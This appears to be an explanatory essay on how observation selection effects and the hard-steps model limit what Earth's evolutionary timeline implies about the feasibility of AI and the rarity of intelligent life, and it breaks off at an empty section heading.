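# How much Earth's history can tell us about the trajectory of AI

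## Why Earth's history may mislead the observers it produced

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) often argue from the history of life on Earth. They reason that evolution produced human intelligence without planning it, so engineers should be able to produce it too. They also argue that complexity will keep growing because it has grown for billions of years, from single cells to brains to civilisations, and that machine intelligence will succeed humanity because later forms of life displaced earlier ones. Since natural selection shaped what humans care about, they expect a similar account to give some idea of what those successors will care about.

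Published versions often combine several of these. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) describes AI as the "natural continuation" of the trajectory that led to multicellular organisms and brains, and suggests that artificial observers could outnumber biological ones if machine intelligences commonly outlast their creators. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that industrial machinery without computers behaved about as flexibly as single-celled organisms, and that the best robots of the day matched the simpler invertebrates. He thought a thousandfold gain in computer power over the next decade might bring machines with the senses and movement of reptiles.

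The reasoning so far treats Earth as a fair sample of what happens on planets, but it is a sample of one. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) points out a second difficulty, which is that people can study the universe only from a place where intelligent life has already appeared. The bias this creates is called an observation selection effect. A planet where life never got beyond bacteria, for example, has no observers of its own to study its history.

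### From evolution to engineering

Of the four forecasts, the one that AI is feasible has been formulated most carefully, as the evolutionary argument for AI. Moravec (1976) gave an early version in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*. He observed that intelligent animals appear on two widely separated branches of the animal kingdom, the vertebrates and the molluscs, whose last common ancestor was something like a hydra with a primitive net of nerves. An octopus, which is a mollusc, can work out how to uncork a bowl to get at the lobster inside. Since evolution had produced intelligence more than once under its own tight constraints, he argued, people should have "great confidence" of doing so "in short order". He compared this to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane, and a few decades after the first successes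 aeroplanes far surpassed them.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) bases the argument on two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence. The second is that if evolution did that, people can produce AI before long, by which he means within centuries. He concludes that there will be AI before long unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it. The second premise rests on the idea that evolution works without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should get there much faster. Chalmers lists ways to resist the argument, including the claim that evolution needed "an enormous amount of luck". To block these objections, he adds to both premises that evolution worked mechanically and without miracles. This does not answer the objection about luck, because a wholly mechanical process can still succeed by a fluke.

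Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, break the argument into smaller steps, which show where luck comes in:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes to produce.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
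4. If building it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do so before too long.
5. So engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before too long.

They take the first premise as well established and grant the fourth. That leaves two inferences, which need different evidence. The first goes from "intelligence evolved here" to "intelligence is not hard to evolve", and the second from "not hard to evolve" to "not extremely hard to build".

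In favour of the inference about building, Shulman, in the slides for *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, treats evolution as an upper bound on difficulty. Evolution explores nearby improvements by random mutation, over large populations and many generations. People have less time and fewer resources, but they have theory and planning, and with these they have mastered fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, all of which are hard for evolution. How far below the bound engineers will come is another matter. Shulman and Bostrom note that optimism on this point needs support from outside the evolutionary argument, and that anyone with enough of it has no use for the argument, since such a person expects engineers to solve even the problems that defeat evolution. (A variant in which engineers rerun evolution on fast computers replaces this optimism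 with an estimate of the computing power required.)

Either way, the bound is only as reliable as the inference about how easily intelligence evolves. If intelligence appears on most planets with life, the bound is one planet's worth of trial and error. But if Earth was the one success among a vast number of planets, the bound has to include all the failures, which makes it too high to be reassuring.

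### What observers were bound to find

Bats find their way by echolocation, a kind of natural sonar. Echolocation and human intelligence both evolved on Earth, but Shulman uses the pair to show that this doesn't make them about equally hard to evolve. If echolocation almost never evolved, nearly all observers would live on planets without it, and people on Earth should have expected to find none. Finding it is therefore a good reason to think that it is not absurdly hard to evolve. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because every observer lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rarely that happens.

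Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with two imaginary worlds. In the first, Non-hard Intelligence, simple algorithms for intelligence are plentiful and easy to find, so a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains. Most planets with life develop human-level intelligence. In the second, Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to them. Evolution needs extraordinary luck to produce human-level intelligence, and does so on only 1 in $10^{1000}$ planets with life. Yet in both worlds, every civilisation that studies its past finds that evolution produced its ancestors.

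A recent review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), restates the contrast as intelligence evolving on 1 planet in 10 versus 1 in $10^{1000}$, and concludes that observers see "identical evidence" in both cases. That is true of the fact that intelligence evolved, but it may not be true of other evidence, such as how long evolution took or what other animals live beside the observers.

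The figure of $10^{1000}$ also depends on an assumption about the size of the universe. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) puts the number of planets in the observable universe at probably no more than $10^{24}$. On Hard Intelligence, the chance that even one of them has a civilisation is at most about $10^{-976}$, so anyone is likely to exist only if the whole universe is enormously larger than the part we can observe. But a sceptic about AI doesn't need such an extreme number. If civilisations arose on 1 planet in $10^{20}$, the observable universe could still hold ten thousand of them, each with an unbroken run of evolutionary successes in its past, yet evolution would fail so often that its success on Earth would give engineers very little encouragement.

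Bayes' rule puts a number on the difference between the bats and the brains. A reasoner gives each hypothesis a starting probability, the prior. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1, gives the posterior, the probability the reasoner should hold after seeing the evidence. With $\theta$ for the unknown quantity and $D$ for the data, Brewer and colleagues write the rule as

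$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta)\,p(D \mid \theta).$$

Take someone evenly divided between two hypotheses, that echolocation exists on 1% of planets with observers like us and that it exists on all of them. The priors are 0.5 and 0.5. The evidence is that Earth has echolocation, and its likelihood is 0.01 on the first hypothesis and 1 on the second. The posterior for common echolocation is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.01} = \frac{100}{101} \approx 0.99.$$

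The hypotheses that echolocation is common and that it is rare began equally probable, and the first is now 100 times as probable as the second. Every planet with observers has intelligence, so the likelihood for intelligence is 1 on both hypotheses and the posterior stays at 0.5. Someone who was 90% sure of Non-hard Intelligence would stay 90% sure. The selection effect therefore removes one reason for rejecting Hard Intelligence but doesn't support it.

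These calculations apply what philosophers call the self-sampling assumption by treating Earth as a random draw from the planets that have observers. Under a rival rule, the self-indication assumption, one's own existence is evidence for worlds with more observers, which favours Non-hard Intelligence from the outset.

### The dates of life on Earth

The earliest dates are rough. Some come from molecular clocks, which use genetic differences between living species to estimate when their ancestors diverged. Others come from traces in rock, but Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution*, warns that chemistry without life can imitate many of the oldest traces. Eukaryotes, the complex cells with a nucleus that make up all animals and plants, are also hard to date. Kay and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary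 assembly of eukaryotes*, infer that much of these cells' machinery came together between 3.0 and 2.25 billion years ago, before they acquired mitochondria, the structures that supply most of their energy. A reply, *Eukaryogenesis* (2026), objects to relying so heavily on one type of analysis.

| Event | Approximate date |
|---|---|
| Earth forms | 4.54 billion years ago |
| Last common ancestor of all living things | 4.2 billion years ago |
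| First tenuous signs of life in rocks | 3.8–3.7 billion years ago |
| Abundant signs of life | from 3.5 billion years ago |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | 3.2–2.8 billion years ago, on most of the geological evidence |
| Great Oxidation Event, a lasting rise in atmospheric oxygen | 2.4–2.3 billion years ago |
| Last common ancestor of eukaryotes | 2 billion years ago |
| Last common ancestor of humans and octopuses | at least 560 million years ago |
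| Last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees | 6 million years ago |
| Land plants die out | 1.0–1.9 billion years from now |
| Sun swells into a red giant | 5 billion years from now |

Plants will die out long before the Sun becomes a red giant, because the Sun brightens steadily as it ages. The added warmth speeds up the weathering of silicate rock, which removes carbon dioxide from the air. This offsets some of the heating but eventually leaves plants with too little carbon dioxide to survive. If weathering responds only weakly to temperature, the carbon dioxide stays in the air and heat kills the plants instead. Most earlier studies estimated that land plants had about another billion years. Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025), in *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*, start from a newer estimate of 1.6 to 1.86 billion. They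 find that plants are still likely to last more than a billion years even if weathering on the sea floor removes a lot of carbon dioxide, though large enough swings in volcanic output could shorten that time. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, used a three-dimensional climate model and estimated up to about 1.8 billion years. Their figure drops to 1.35 billion if carbon dioxide does run low and no plant can survive below the conventional minimum of 10 parts per million.

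In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) place the arrival of humans about 70 to 80% of the way through Earth's habitable window, the span during which the planet can support life. That window is about 5 to 6 billion years long, counted from the first living things to the last land plants. Observers had to appear before it closed, but they didn't have to appear so near its end. Models of "hard steps" start from this late arrival. Hard steps are changes that intelligent life required and that would normally take longer than the whole window.

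### What the effect distorts and what it leaves alone

*Bayesian evidence for the prevalence of waterworlds* (2016) has a formula that separates the two. Let $\theta$ be any feature of a planet and $O$ the presence of observers. Then

$$p_{\oplus}(\theta) \propto p(\theta)\,p(O \mid \theta),$$

where $p(\theta)$ describes how the feature varies across all planets and $p_{\oplus}(\theta)$ how it varies across the planets that observers call home. If observers are equally likely whatever the value of $\theta$, the last factor makes no difference and Earth is an ordinary sample. If they are not, Earth may be a freak, and its inhabitants could not tell from that feature alone.

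Earth's history is most plainly misleading about events that observers needed in order to exist. Mills and colleagues list the five transitions that writers most often propose as improbable: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Human observers required all five, so the fact that they happened here tells us nothing about how often they happen elsewhere. Shulman and Bostrom add nervous systems, the layout of the Solar System and the laws of physics. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* holds that we can argue a step was probable only if it occurred outside the human line of descent, as with the steps that led to octopuses. Ancestry is a useful guide, but the real test is whether observers needed the step to exist. Oxygen-releasing photosynthesis arose in the ancestors of cyanobacteria, well outside the human line,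 yet humans could not exist without it.

Other distortions are less obvious. Life seems to have begun soon after Earth became habitable, but this may be weak evidence that life begins easily. *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2011) argues that if evolution needs 3.5 billion years to turn the simplest organisms into ones that can ask questions, observers must find themselves on a planet where life started early, however rarely life starts. Planets that suffered the worst impacts and eruptions have nobody to study the damage, so *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) warns against inferring from Earth's record how finely balanced such catastrophes must be for intelligence to appear. According to *Bayesian evidence for the prevalence of waterworlds*, even the share of argon in Earth's atmosphere may be atypical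 if it correlates with something life depends on, such as the abundance of water.

The bias doesn't affect features that observers could have done without and that have no such link to the things they needed. Echolocation is a clear example. Even there the evidence is conditional, because bats evolved on a planet that already had complex cells, animals and nervous systems. Their sonar is a reason to think that echolocation evolves readily once a planet has all of these, but we can't infer from bats how many planets get that far.

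## The hard-steps model of how intelligent life arose

Earth passed every step on the way to observers, but that does not show how probable the steps were. How late it passed the last one may be better evidence.

### Carter's three cases

In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, the physicist Brandon Carter (1983) compared three lengths of time. Evolution took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilisation on Earth. He assumed the Sun would keep the planet habitable for about 10 billion years in all. The third, $\bar{t}$, is the unknown average time evolution would take to produce such a civilisation on planets like Earth if they stayed habitable indefinitely.

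Carter saw no connection between the pace of evolution and the lifetime of the Sun. Evolution is slow because living things are complicated, and the Sun burns slowly because gravity is weak. So $\bar{t}$ might be far shorter than the habitable window or far longer, but it would be a coincidence if the two were about equal. He set that middle case aside, to be reconsidered only if the evidence went against both of the others.

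If $\bar{t}$ were far shorter than the window, civilisations would normally appear early. Ours appeared after a large part of the window had passed, and Carter could think of no particular reason for the delay, so he rejected this case too.

That left the case in which $\bar{t}$ is far longer than the window. Most habitable planets then run out of time before a civilisation appears, and civilisations arise only where evolution went unusually fast. Since extremely fast runs are rarer than moderately fast ones, most planets with civilisations should have used a good part of the window, as Earth has. Carter concluded that this is probably our situation and that civilisations like ours are likely to be "exceedingly rare".

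### Five locks and one hour

Carter estimated that natural selection could transform even a species like ours in under 100,000 years through changes that raise breeding success by only 1% or so. He therefore attributed most of the 4 billion years to evolution wandering as conditions changed. In his model, intelligence requires a series of steps, each with a constant chance of happening per unit of time. Steps that normally come quickly, such as the evolution of eyes, hardly affect the total, so he left them out and kept only the hard steps, whose expected waiting times exceed the window.

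The economist Robin Hanson illustrates the consequences with an example in *The Great Filter* (1998). Someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks have one to five dials, with ten numbers on each, so each lock takes on average ten times as long as the one before. Only about one attempt in ten thousand succeeds within the hour, and the last column of the table gives the average times in those attempts.

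| Lock | Expected time with no deadline (hours) | Average time when all five open within the hour (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | – | 0.24 |

In the attempts that succeed within the hour, the two easy locks take about as long as they usually would. The two hardest locks take the same average time as each other, although one is ten times as hard, and the time left at the end has that same average. Shulman and Bostrom add that a lock with an expected time of a million years would still average between 0.2 and 0.3 hours in the successful attempts. This is because an attempt can succeed only if it opens that lock within the hour, however unlikely that is.

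### Where the formulas come from

Suppose $n$ hard steps must happen in order within a window of length $L$. Step $i$ has a chance $\lambda_i$ of happening per unit of time, so the probability density of its waiting time $s_i$ is $\lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i s_i}$. For a hard step, $\lambda_i L$ is much smaller than 1, so the exponential stays close to 1 throughout the window and the density is roughly constant at $\lambda_i$. Multiplying the densities for all the steps gives approximately $\lambda_1 \lambda_2 \cdots \lambda_n$, which is the same for every combination of waiting times that fits into the window.

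The chance of finishing by time $t$ is therefore this constant multiplied by the volume of the region in which the waiting times add up to no more than $t$. For two steps the region is a triangle of area $t^2/2$, and for $n$ steps its volume is $t^n/n!$. So

$$P(\text{finished by } t) \approx \lambda_1 \lambda_2 \cdots \lambda_n \, \frac{t^n}{n!}.$$

Observers exist only where all the steps finished by $L$. Dividing by the chance of that, the rates and the factorial cancel:

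$$P(\text{finished by } t \mid \text{finished by } L) = \left(\frac{t}{L}\right)^n.$$

With one hard step, success is equally likely to come at any time in the window. With five, half of all successes come in the last 13% of it. The average finishing time is

$$\int_0^L t \, \frac{n t^{n-1}}{L^n} \, dt = \frac{n}{n+1} L,$$

which leaves $L/(n+1)$ at the end. The gaps between steps have this same average. Because the density is flat, the $n$ waiting times and the time left over behave like the pieces of a stick broken at $n$ random points, and no piece is special. The $r$-th step comes on average at $rL/(n+1)$.

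Hard steps are equally spaced only on average, though descriptions of the model often omit that qualification. Five steps divide a window of 5.5 billion years into six intervals that average 0.92 billion years each. In a typical history, the shortest would be about 0.15 billion years and the longest about 2.2 billion. Hanson argues in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that without hard steps, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the typical gap between major changes to roughly match the time Earth has left. The match supports the model only weakly, because a poor match would have been nearly as consistent with it.

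Because the rates cancel, we can infer from the timing how many hard steps there were, but not how hard they were. Carter noted that a single step with an expected time ten billion times as long as the window would be enough to make our civilisation the only one in the galaxy. Intelligence could therefore be extraordinarily rare even if $n$ is small. In *The Great Filter*, Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) apply the same idea to the Great Filter, which is whatever makes it so unlikely that dead matter becomes a civilisation that visibly spreads through space. They write that the name is misleading if the filter consists of hard steps, because nothing stops evolution and the steps merely take too long.

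*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) points out that cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953. A cell becomes cancerous after collecting several mutations, each of which would normally take much longer than a lifetime to arise in any one cell. But people have about 30 trillion cells, and in about 40% of people at least one becomes cancerous. The timing of cancer follows the predicted power law, and researchers sometimes use the exponent to infer how many mutations were needed, typically six or seven. They can check the formula against many patients, but we have only one planet to check it against for the evolution of observers.

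### Counting the steps on Earth

Setting the time Earth has left equal to its expected value, $L/(n+1)$, gives

$$n = \frac{t}{L-t}.$$

If humans appeared 4.5 billion years into a window of 5.5 billion, the best guess for $n$ is 4.5, or about four to five steps, with a wide margin. With seven steps, the chance of finishing as early as humans did is $(4.5/5.5)^7$, or about 25%. Shulman and Bostrom report that Hanson got 21% for seven steps and 1.1 billion years remaining. His figure, $(4.4/5.5)^7$, is lower only because it places humanity's arrival 0.1 billion years earlier.

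The remaining time is strong evidence against dozens of hard steps, but poor evidence for choosing among small numbers, such as between two and eight. An arrival at about this date is only 2.2 times as probable with five steps as with one, and about 1.4 times as probable with five as with ten. But it is more than 800 times as probable with five steps as with fifty, and with a hundred steps the chance of finishing this early is about two in a billion.

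Estimates of $n$ have changed with estimates of how long Earth will stay habitable. In 1983 Carter thought that the Sun was about halfway through its useful life, which allowed only one or two hard steps. This surprised him, because the fossil record had given him the impression of steady progress through many difficult stages, perhaps several tens. He concluded that either some unforeseen change in the climate would make Earth uninhabitable much sooner than the Sun's fuel supply suggested, or many famous developments in human ancestry had been unnecessary. He leaned towards the second possibility, remarking that there was no obvious reason why civilisation could not have arisen among egg-laying animals.

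The first turned out to be more accurate. In 1992 Ken Caldeira and James Kasting estimated that the brightening Sun would end plant life in about 0.9 billion years. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), Carter used this shorter future and raised his range to between four and eight steps. He preferred six if life began on Mars and reached Earth on meteorites, and five if it began here. His six steps were the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, complex cells, sexual reproduction, large animals and human civilisation. Andrew Watson in 2008 and David Waltham in 2017 also estimated four or five steps, based on about a billion remaining years.

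Hanson had instead used the number of steps to predict how much time was left. In 1998 he estimated from the fossil record that there were seven to nine steps, typically 0.3 billion years apart. He predicted from this that Earth's window would close in about 0.3 billion years, and offered the prediction as a test of the model. Climate models now suggest that land plants will survive much longer than that. If they last another 1.86 billion years, a chain of eight hard steps would finish as early as ours did only about 6% of the time. This is stronger evidence against his number of steps than against the model.

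Hanson and colleagues later combined estimates from two intervals. From a remaining habitable time of 1.1 billion years, they estimated 3.9 steps. From the interval between Earth's becoming habitable and the first life, which they took to be 0.4 billion years, they estimated 12.5, with a range of 5.7 to 26 because of uncertainty about when life began. They settled on a middle estimate of at least six. This gives the second figure too much weight. A quick start to life would be unremarkable even with only five steps, since any given gap would then be 0.4 billion years or less about a third of the time.

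The latest revision brings the estimated number of hard steps, $n$, back down. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, estimate that land plants have up to 1.86 billion years left if rock weathering responds only weakly to temperature. Dividing the 4.4 billion years since liquid water appeared by 1.86 billion gives about 2.4 steps. Heavy asteroid bombardment may have kept Earth uninhabitable until 3.9 billion years ago, in which case $n$ would be 2.1. At the other extreme of the weathering behaviour they tested, plants have only half a billion years left, and $n$ would be almost nine.

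Carter wrote in 2007 that two hard steps would be more likely if Earth had at least 2 billion habitable years left, and the longest estimates are now close to that. Graham and colleagues suggest that fewer steps may mean intelligent life is more common than some have argued, though even a single hard step could make it extremely rare.

### Hard steps in recent history

The model also limits how many hard steps could have fallen within a short period. Suppose the emergence of humans was itself the last of $n$ hard steps. The other $n-1$ then lie scattered at random over the preceding 4.5 billion years, and the chance that at least one of them fell within the last $w$ years is

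$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{w}{t}\right)^{n-1}.$$

| Chance of a further hard step | $n=3$ | $n=5$ | $n=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split (6 million years) | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| In the last 100 million years | 4% | 9% | 18% |
| Since the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses (560 million years) | 23% | 41% | 70% |

A second hard step since the split from chimpanzees is very unlikely on any of these counts. Shulman and Bostrom think this may help narrow down where the difficulty of engineering AI could lie. It is evidence against the idea that turning an ape's brain into a human one took a series of separate strokes of luck, each normally requiring billions of years. But the calculation assumes that one hard step did happen recently, and it puts no limit on how improbable that step was.

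Hanson suggests that the last hard step may have been the egg that let animals breed on land, about 0.3 billion years ago, and that everything since then has been "the steady working out of new possibilities". If so, the last 6 million years contained no hard step. A model with five hard steps gives close to even odds of another one in the longer period since the ancestor humans share with octopuses, so the dates do little to show that large brains evolved easily once there were simple nervous systems.

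### What happens when the assumptions change

A step can require several things at once, and its chance per year can rise over time. Hanson and colleagues consider a step that requires a species to have the right kind of eye, hand and stomach together, where the available variety of each organ grows steadily. The chance of getting all three grows as the cube of the time, so this one step counts as three in the formula. The $n$ inferred from Earth's timing is therefore the power of time with which the chance of success grows, and it may differ from the number of events a biologist would list.

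Fixed delays reduce the estimated number of hard steps. If evolution had to wait a time $D$ for something that was bound to happen, such as a slow build-up of oxygen, the window $L$ and the time taken $t$ both shrink by $D$, and the estimate becomes $(t-D)/(L-t)$. A delay of 2 billion years would lower the estimate for Earth from 4.5 steps to 2.5.

Whether the steps must happen in a fixed order matters less. Carter's original formula let them happen in any order. *Is the Strong Anthropic Principle Too Weak?* objects that each step may become possible only after the one before it, and shows that success is then less likely than Carter calculated, by a factor of $n!$ for very hard steps (120 for five steps). But the chance of success still grows as $t^n$, so the formula for the timing is unchanged. Shulman and Bostrom write that letting some steps happen in any order sharpens the upper limit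 on $n$. For very hard steps, however, it does not change the limit.

Dead ends are more troublesome, because they can make intelligence rare without leaving any trace in the dates. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets but that only a few designs can be scaled up to human intelligence. Whichever design comes first fills the available niches and keeps out the rest, so a planet that starts with a bad design never produces human-level intelligence. If the first design is a good one, intelligence evolves on the usual schedule, and the planet's inhabitants would see nothing odd in their past even though it depended on a one-time chance event. The limits in the table apply only to steps that evolution can keep attempting, so an event of this kind could have happened at any time, including the last 6 million years.

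The model also assumes that each step is permanent, but an asteroid might wipe out every species that carries a new innovation. If such a disaster came once every billion years on average, an innovation would have a 14% chance of surviving a wait of 2 billion years for the next step, and a 61% chance of surviving a wait of half a billion years. Planets with observers would then tend to have passed their steps in quicker succession, and the standard formula would count too few steps. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) extends Carter's model to include both such disasters and dead ends. Shulman and Bostrom expect the correction to be small at plausible rates of disaster, since longer periods also give the hard steps more chances to happen.

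*Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium* (2009) challenges Carter's starting assumption that the habitable window and the typical pace of evolution are definite and independent quantities. If outside events disturb living planets across the galaxy, in ways that change over its history, there may be no fixed timescale to compare. The two timescales are also not independent if changes in Earth's environment set the pace of evolution, as in the geobiological explanation of why humans appeared late.

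Carter's conclusion also depends on how widely he spread his initial guesses about $\bar{t}$. He let it range over so many orders of magnitude that very little of the probability fell near the length of the window. The effect of the evidence can be calculated for a single step, again treating Earth as a random draw from the planets with observers. An arrival about 4.5 billion years into a 5.5-billion-year window is some 350 times less probable if $\bar{t}$ is a tenth of the window than if it is vastly longer. (Carter's 1983 figures, 4 billion years out of 10, give a factor of only about 5, so the shorter window has strengthened his case against easy evolution.) But the date is only 1.4 times less probable if $\bar{t}$ equals the window than if it is $10^{1000}$ times as long. The lateness of humans is therefore good evidence that intelligence doesn't usually evolve within a few hundred million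 years, but it barely distinguishes a world where intelligence evolves on most habitable planets from one where it almost never does. Someone with biological reasons for putting $\bar{t}$ at 5 or 10 billion years could keep that estimate.

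## Estimating the odds from the dates of life's major transitions

The hard-steps model assumes that certain steps were hard and uses the dates to count them. Researchers can also use the same mathematics to estimate how hard each step is likely to have been, by first choosing the steps and then dating them from fossils and genes.

### What one date shows

As in the hard-steps model, a step with rate $\lambda$ (and so an expected time of $1/\lambda$) happens at time $t$ with probability density $\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$. Observers who needed the step must divide this by the chance that it happened before the window closed at $L$:

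$$p(t \mid \lambda) = \frac{\lambda e^{-\lambda t}}{1-e^{-\lambda L}}.$$

With $t$ fixed at the observed date, this is the likelihood that goes into Bayes' rule. When the rate is fast, $e^{-\lambda t}$ is tiny unless the step came early, so a late date is strong evidence against a fast rate. When the rate is very slow, the numerator is close to $\lambda$ and the denominator is close to $\lambda L$, so the likelihood levels off at $1/L$ instead of dropping to zero.

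The table assumes a window of 5.5 billion years and compares how probable the date is under each expected time with how probable it would be if the step were almost impossible. A figure of 4 means that the date is four times as probable under that expected time.

| Expected time of the step (billion years) | Step happened after 0.25 billion years | Step happened after 4.5 billion years |
|---|---|---|
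| 0.01 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.25 | 8.1 | practically 0 |
| 1 | 4.3 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| $10^{1000}$ | 1 | 1 |

A date in the second half of the window best fits the slowest rates. A date in the first half best fits a rate whose expected time is close to the observed one, but here that rate fits at most about 8 times better than the slowest rates. Dates can therefore rule out a fast step, but not an almost impossible one.

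### Four transitions and their priors

*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) extends this to a chain in which each step can begin only after the previous one has happened. If every step is very slow, the rates cancel as before and the likelihood approaches $n!/L^n$, which is again above zero.

The estimate uses four transitions that human intelligence required and whose difficulty is still very uncertain. Its main calculations assume that Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago, life began 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells appeared 1.8 billion years ago, sexual reproduction appeared 1.2 billion years ago, and language and intelligence arrived around the present. They also assume that Earth's habitable period lasts 5.2 billion years.

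The calculation also uses a log-uniform prior for each expected time. This prior gives equal weight to every power of ten, so 1 to 10 billion years gets as much as 10 to 100 billion, which represents ignorance of even the rough size of the number. The prior needs finite bounds. The lower bound was $10^{-14}$ billion years, about five minutes, because bacteria cannot divide much faster than that. The upper bound was $10^{10}$ billion years, about two billion times the length of the window.

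The results give the probability that the transitions happen at rates high enough for a planet like Earth to have more than a given chance of completing the chain.

| Steps | Better than 1%: prior → posterior | Better than 1 in $10^{12}$: prior → posterior | Better than 1 in $10^{24}$: prior → posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 0.42 → 0.026 | 0.66 → 0.25 | 0.94 → 0.68 |
| Life, complex cells, intelligence | 0.27 → 0.0022 | 0.51 → 0.059 | 0.84 → 0.30 |
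| Life, complex cells, sex, intelligence | 0.18 → 0.0003 | 0.39 → 0.014 | 0.71 → 0.11 |

The four-step model puts 89% of the posterior probability on chances worse than 1 in $10^{24}$, at which we would probably be alone in the observable universe. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that intelligent life is exceptionally rare if it needs similar transitions elsewhere. The figures depend on the dates used. Assuming an earlier start for life, an earlier origin of sex and a window of 5.8 billion years raises the last figure in the first column ninefold, but only to 0.0027.

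### How much the priors decide

Part of the pessimism comes from the priors alone. About 61% of the probability in each prior is on expected times shorter than the window. Since the priors are independent, the prior probability that all four steps have expected times that short is 0.61⁴, or about 14%. Each additional step would lower it further.

The dates then rule out nearly all of the fast rates. If a prior includes expected times as short as five minutes, most of its optimistic weight is on rates that would have produced intelligence almost at once, and Earth's history excludes those. The remaining expected times range from somewhat below the window's length to the upper bound, and the likelihood barely changes across most of that range.

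For two steps, the range above the window's length forms a square with sides a little over nine powers of ten long. The combinations with a better than 1% chance of success fill a small triangle in one corner, about 2% of the area, which is close to the 2.6% in the table. Raising the upper bound to $10^{20}$ billion years would make the square's area about four times as large and cut the 2.6% to roughly a quarter of its value, without any new evidence about evolution.

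If each step in the three-step model normally takes 5.2 billion years, the length of the window, the chance of completing all three in time is 8%. Earth's dates would be only 1.08 times as probable if each step were almost impossible. So the dates barely distinguish a chance of 8% from one that is practically zero, and the posterior depends on how much probability the prior gives to slow steps.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worked out how far they would have to lower the upper bound to reach a more hopeful answer.

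| Number of steps | Upper bound that puts 10% of the posterior on a better than 10% chance of intelligence (billion years) | Upper bound that puts 50% there (billion years) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,300 | about 16 |
| 3 | about 40 | about 6 |
| 4 | about 16 | about 4 |

To give even 10% of the weight to a better than 10% chance, a reasoner considering three steps must therefore be sure in advance that no step normally takes more than 40 billion years, about eight times the length of the window. They consider such limits unrealistically low. Their analogy is a protein of 300 units, which has more than $10^{285}$ possible shapes. Real proteins fold within seconds because evolution selected sequences that do so, but before life began there was no selection to make the steps easier. If a transition needed one particular combination of many elements, its expected time could be immense.

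This is a good reason not to exclude very slow steps, but it doesn't show that they deserve as much weight as the log-uniform prior gives them. Nobody knows whether the origin of life or of language was a search of that kind. A biologist who knew of a plausible gradual route to each transition could reasonably put most of the prior probability within a few powers of ten of the window's length, and the dates would give little reason to change that.

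Even if new fossils showed that complex cells are 3 billion years old, the expected time for them to evolve could still exceed 1,000 billion years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think a second independent origin of the same transition, or a discovery that Earth will stay habitable far longer than expected, would be much stronger evidence. They report that allowing for the late rise of oxygen weakens their conclusion, but adopting the self-indication assumption overturns it.

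Their model also makes a prediction that astronomers can test. Red dwarf stars last about a trillion years, some 200 times as long as Earth's window. The chance of completing $n$ slow steps grows as the $n$th power of the time available, so if observers require two such steps, a red dwarf's planet should be about 40,000 times as likely as Earth to produce them. If they require four, it should be more than a billion times as likely. Yet we orbit the Sun rather than a red dwarf, so they infer that something must make red dwarfs at least 10,000 times less hospitable to complex life. If climate models showed that planets of red dwarfs are as habitable as Earth, that would count against their model.

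Another dispute is over whether Earth's transitions are relevant to other planets. According to a letter in *Inference*, the astronomer Charles Lineweaver seems to accept the low odds for Earth but sees no reason to think that the transitions in our ancestry happen elsewhere. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if there were a much easier route to intelligence, most observers would have taken it, and we should expect to find it in our own past. If instead a great many difficult routes together made intelligence likely, one of them would usually succeed early, but humans came late. That limits the combined probability of the routes, though only loosely, because it is a single date.

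### How soon life began

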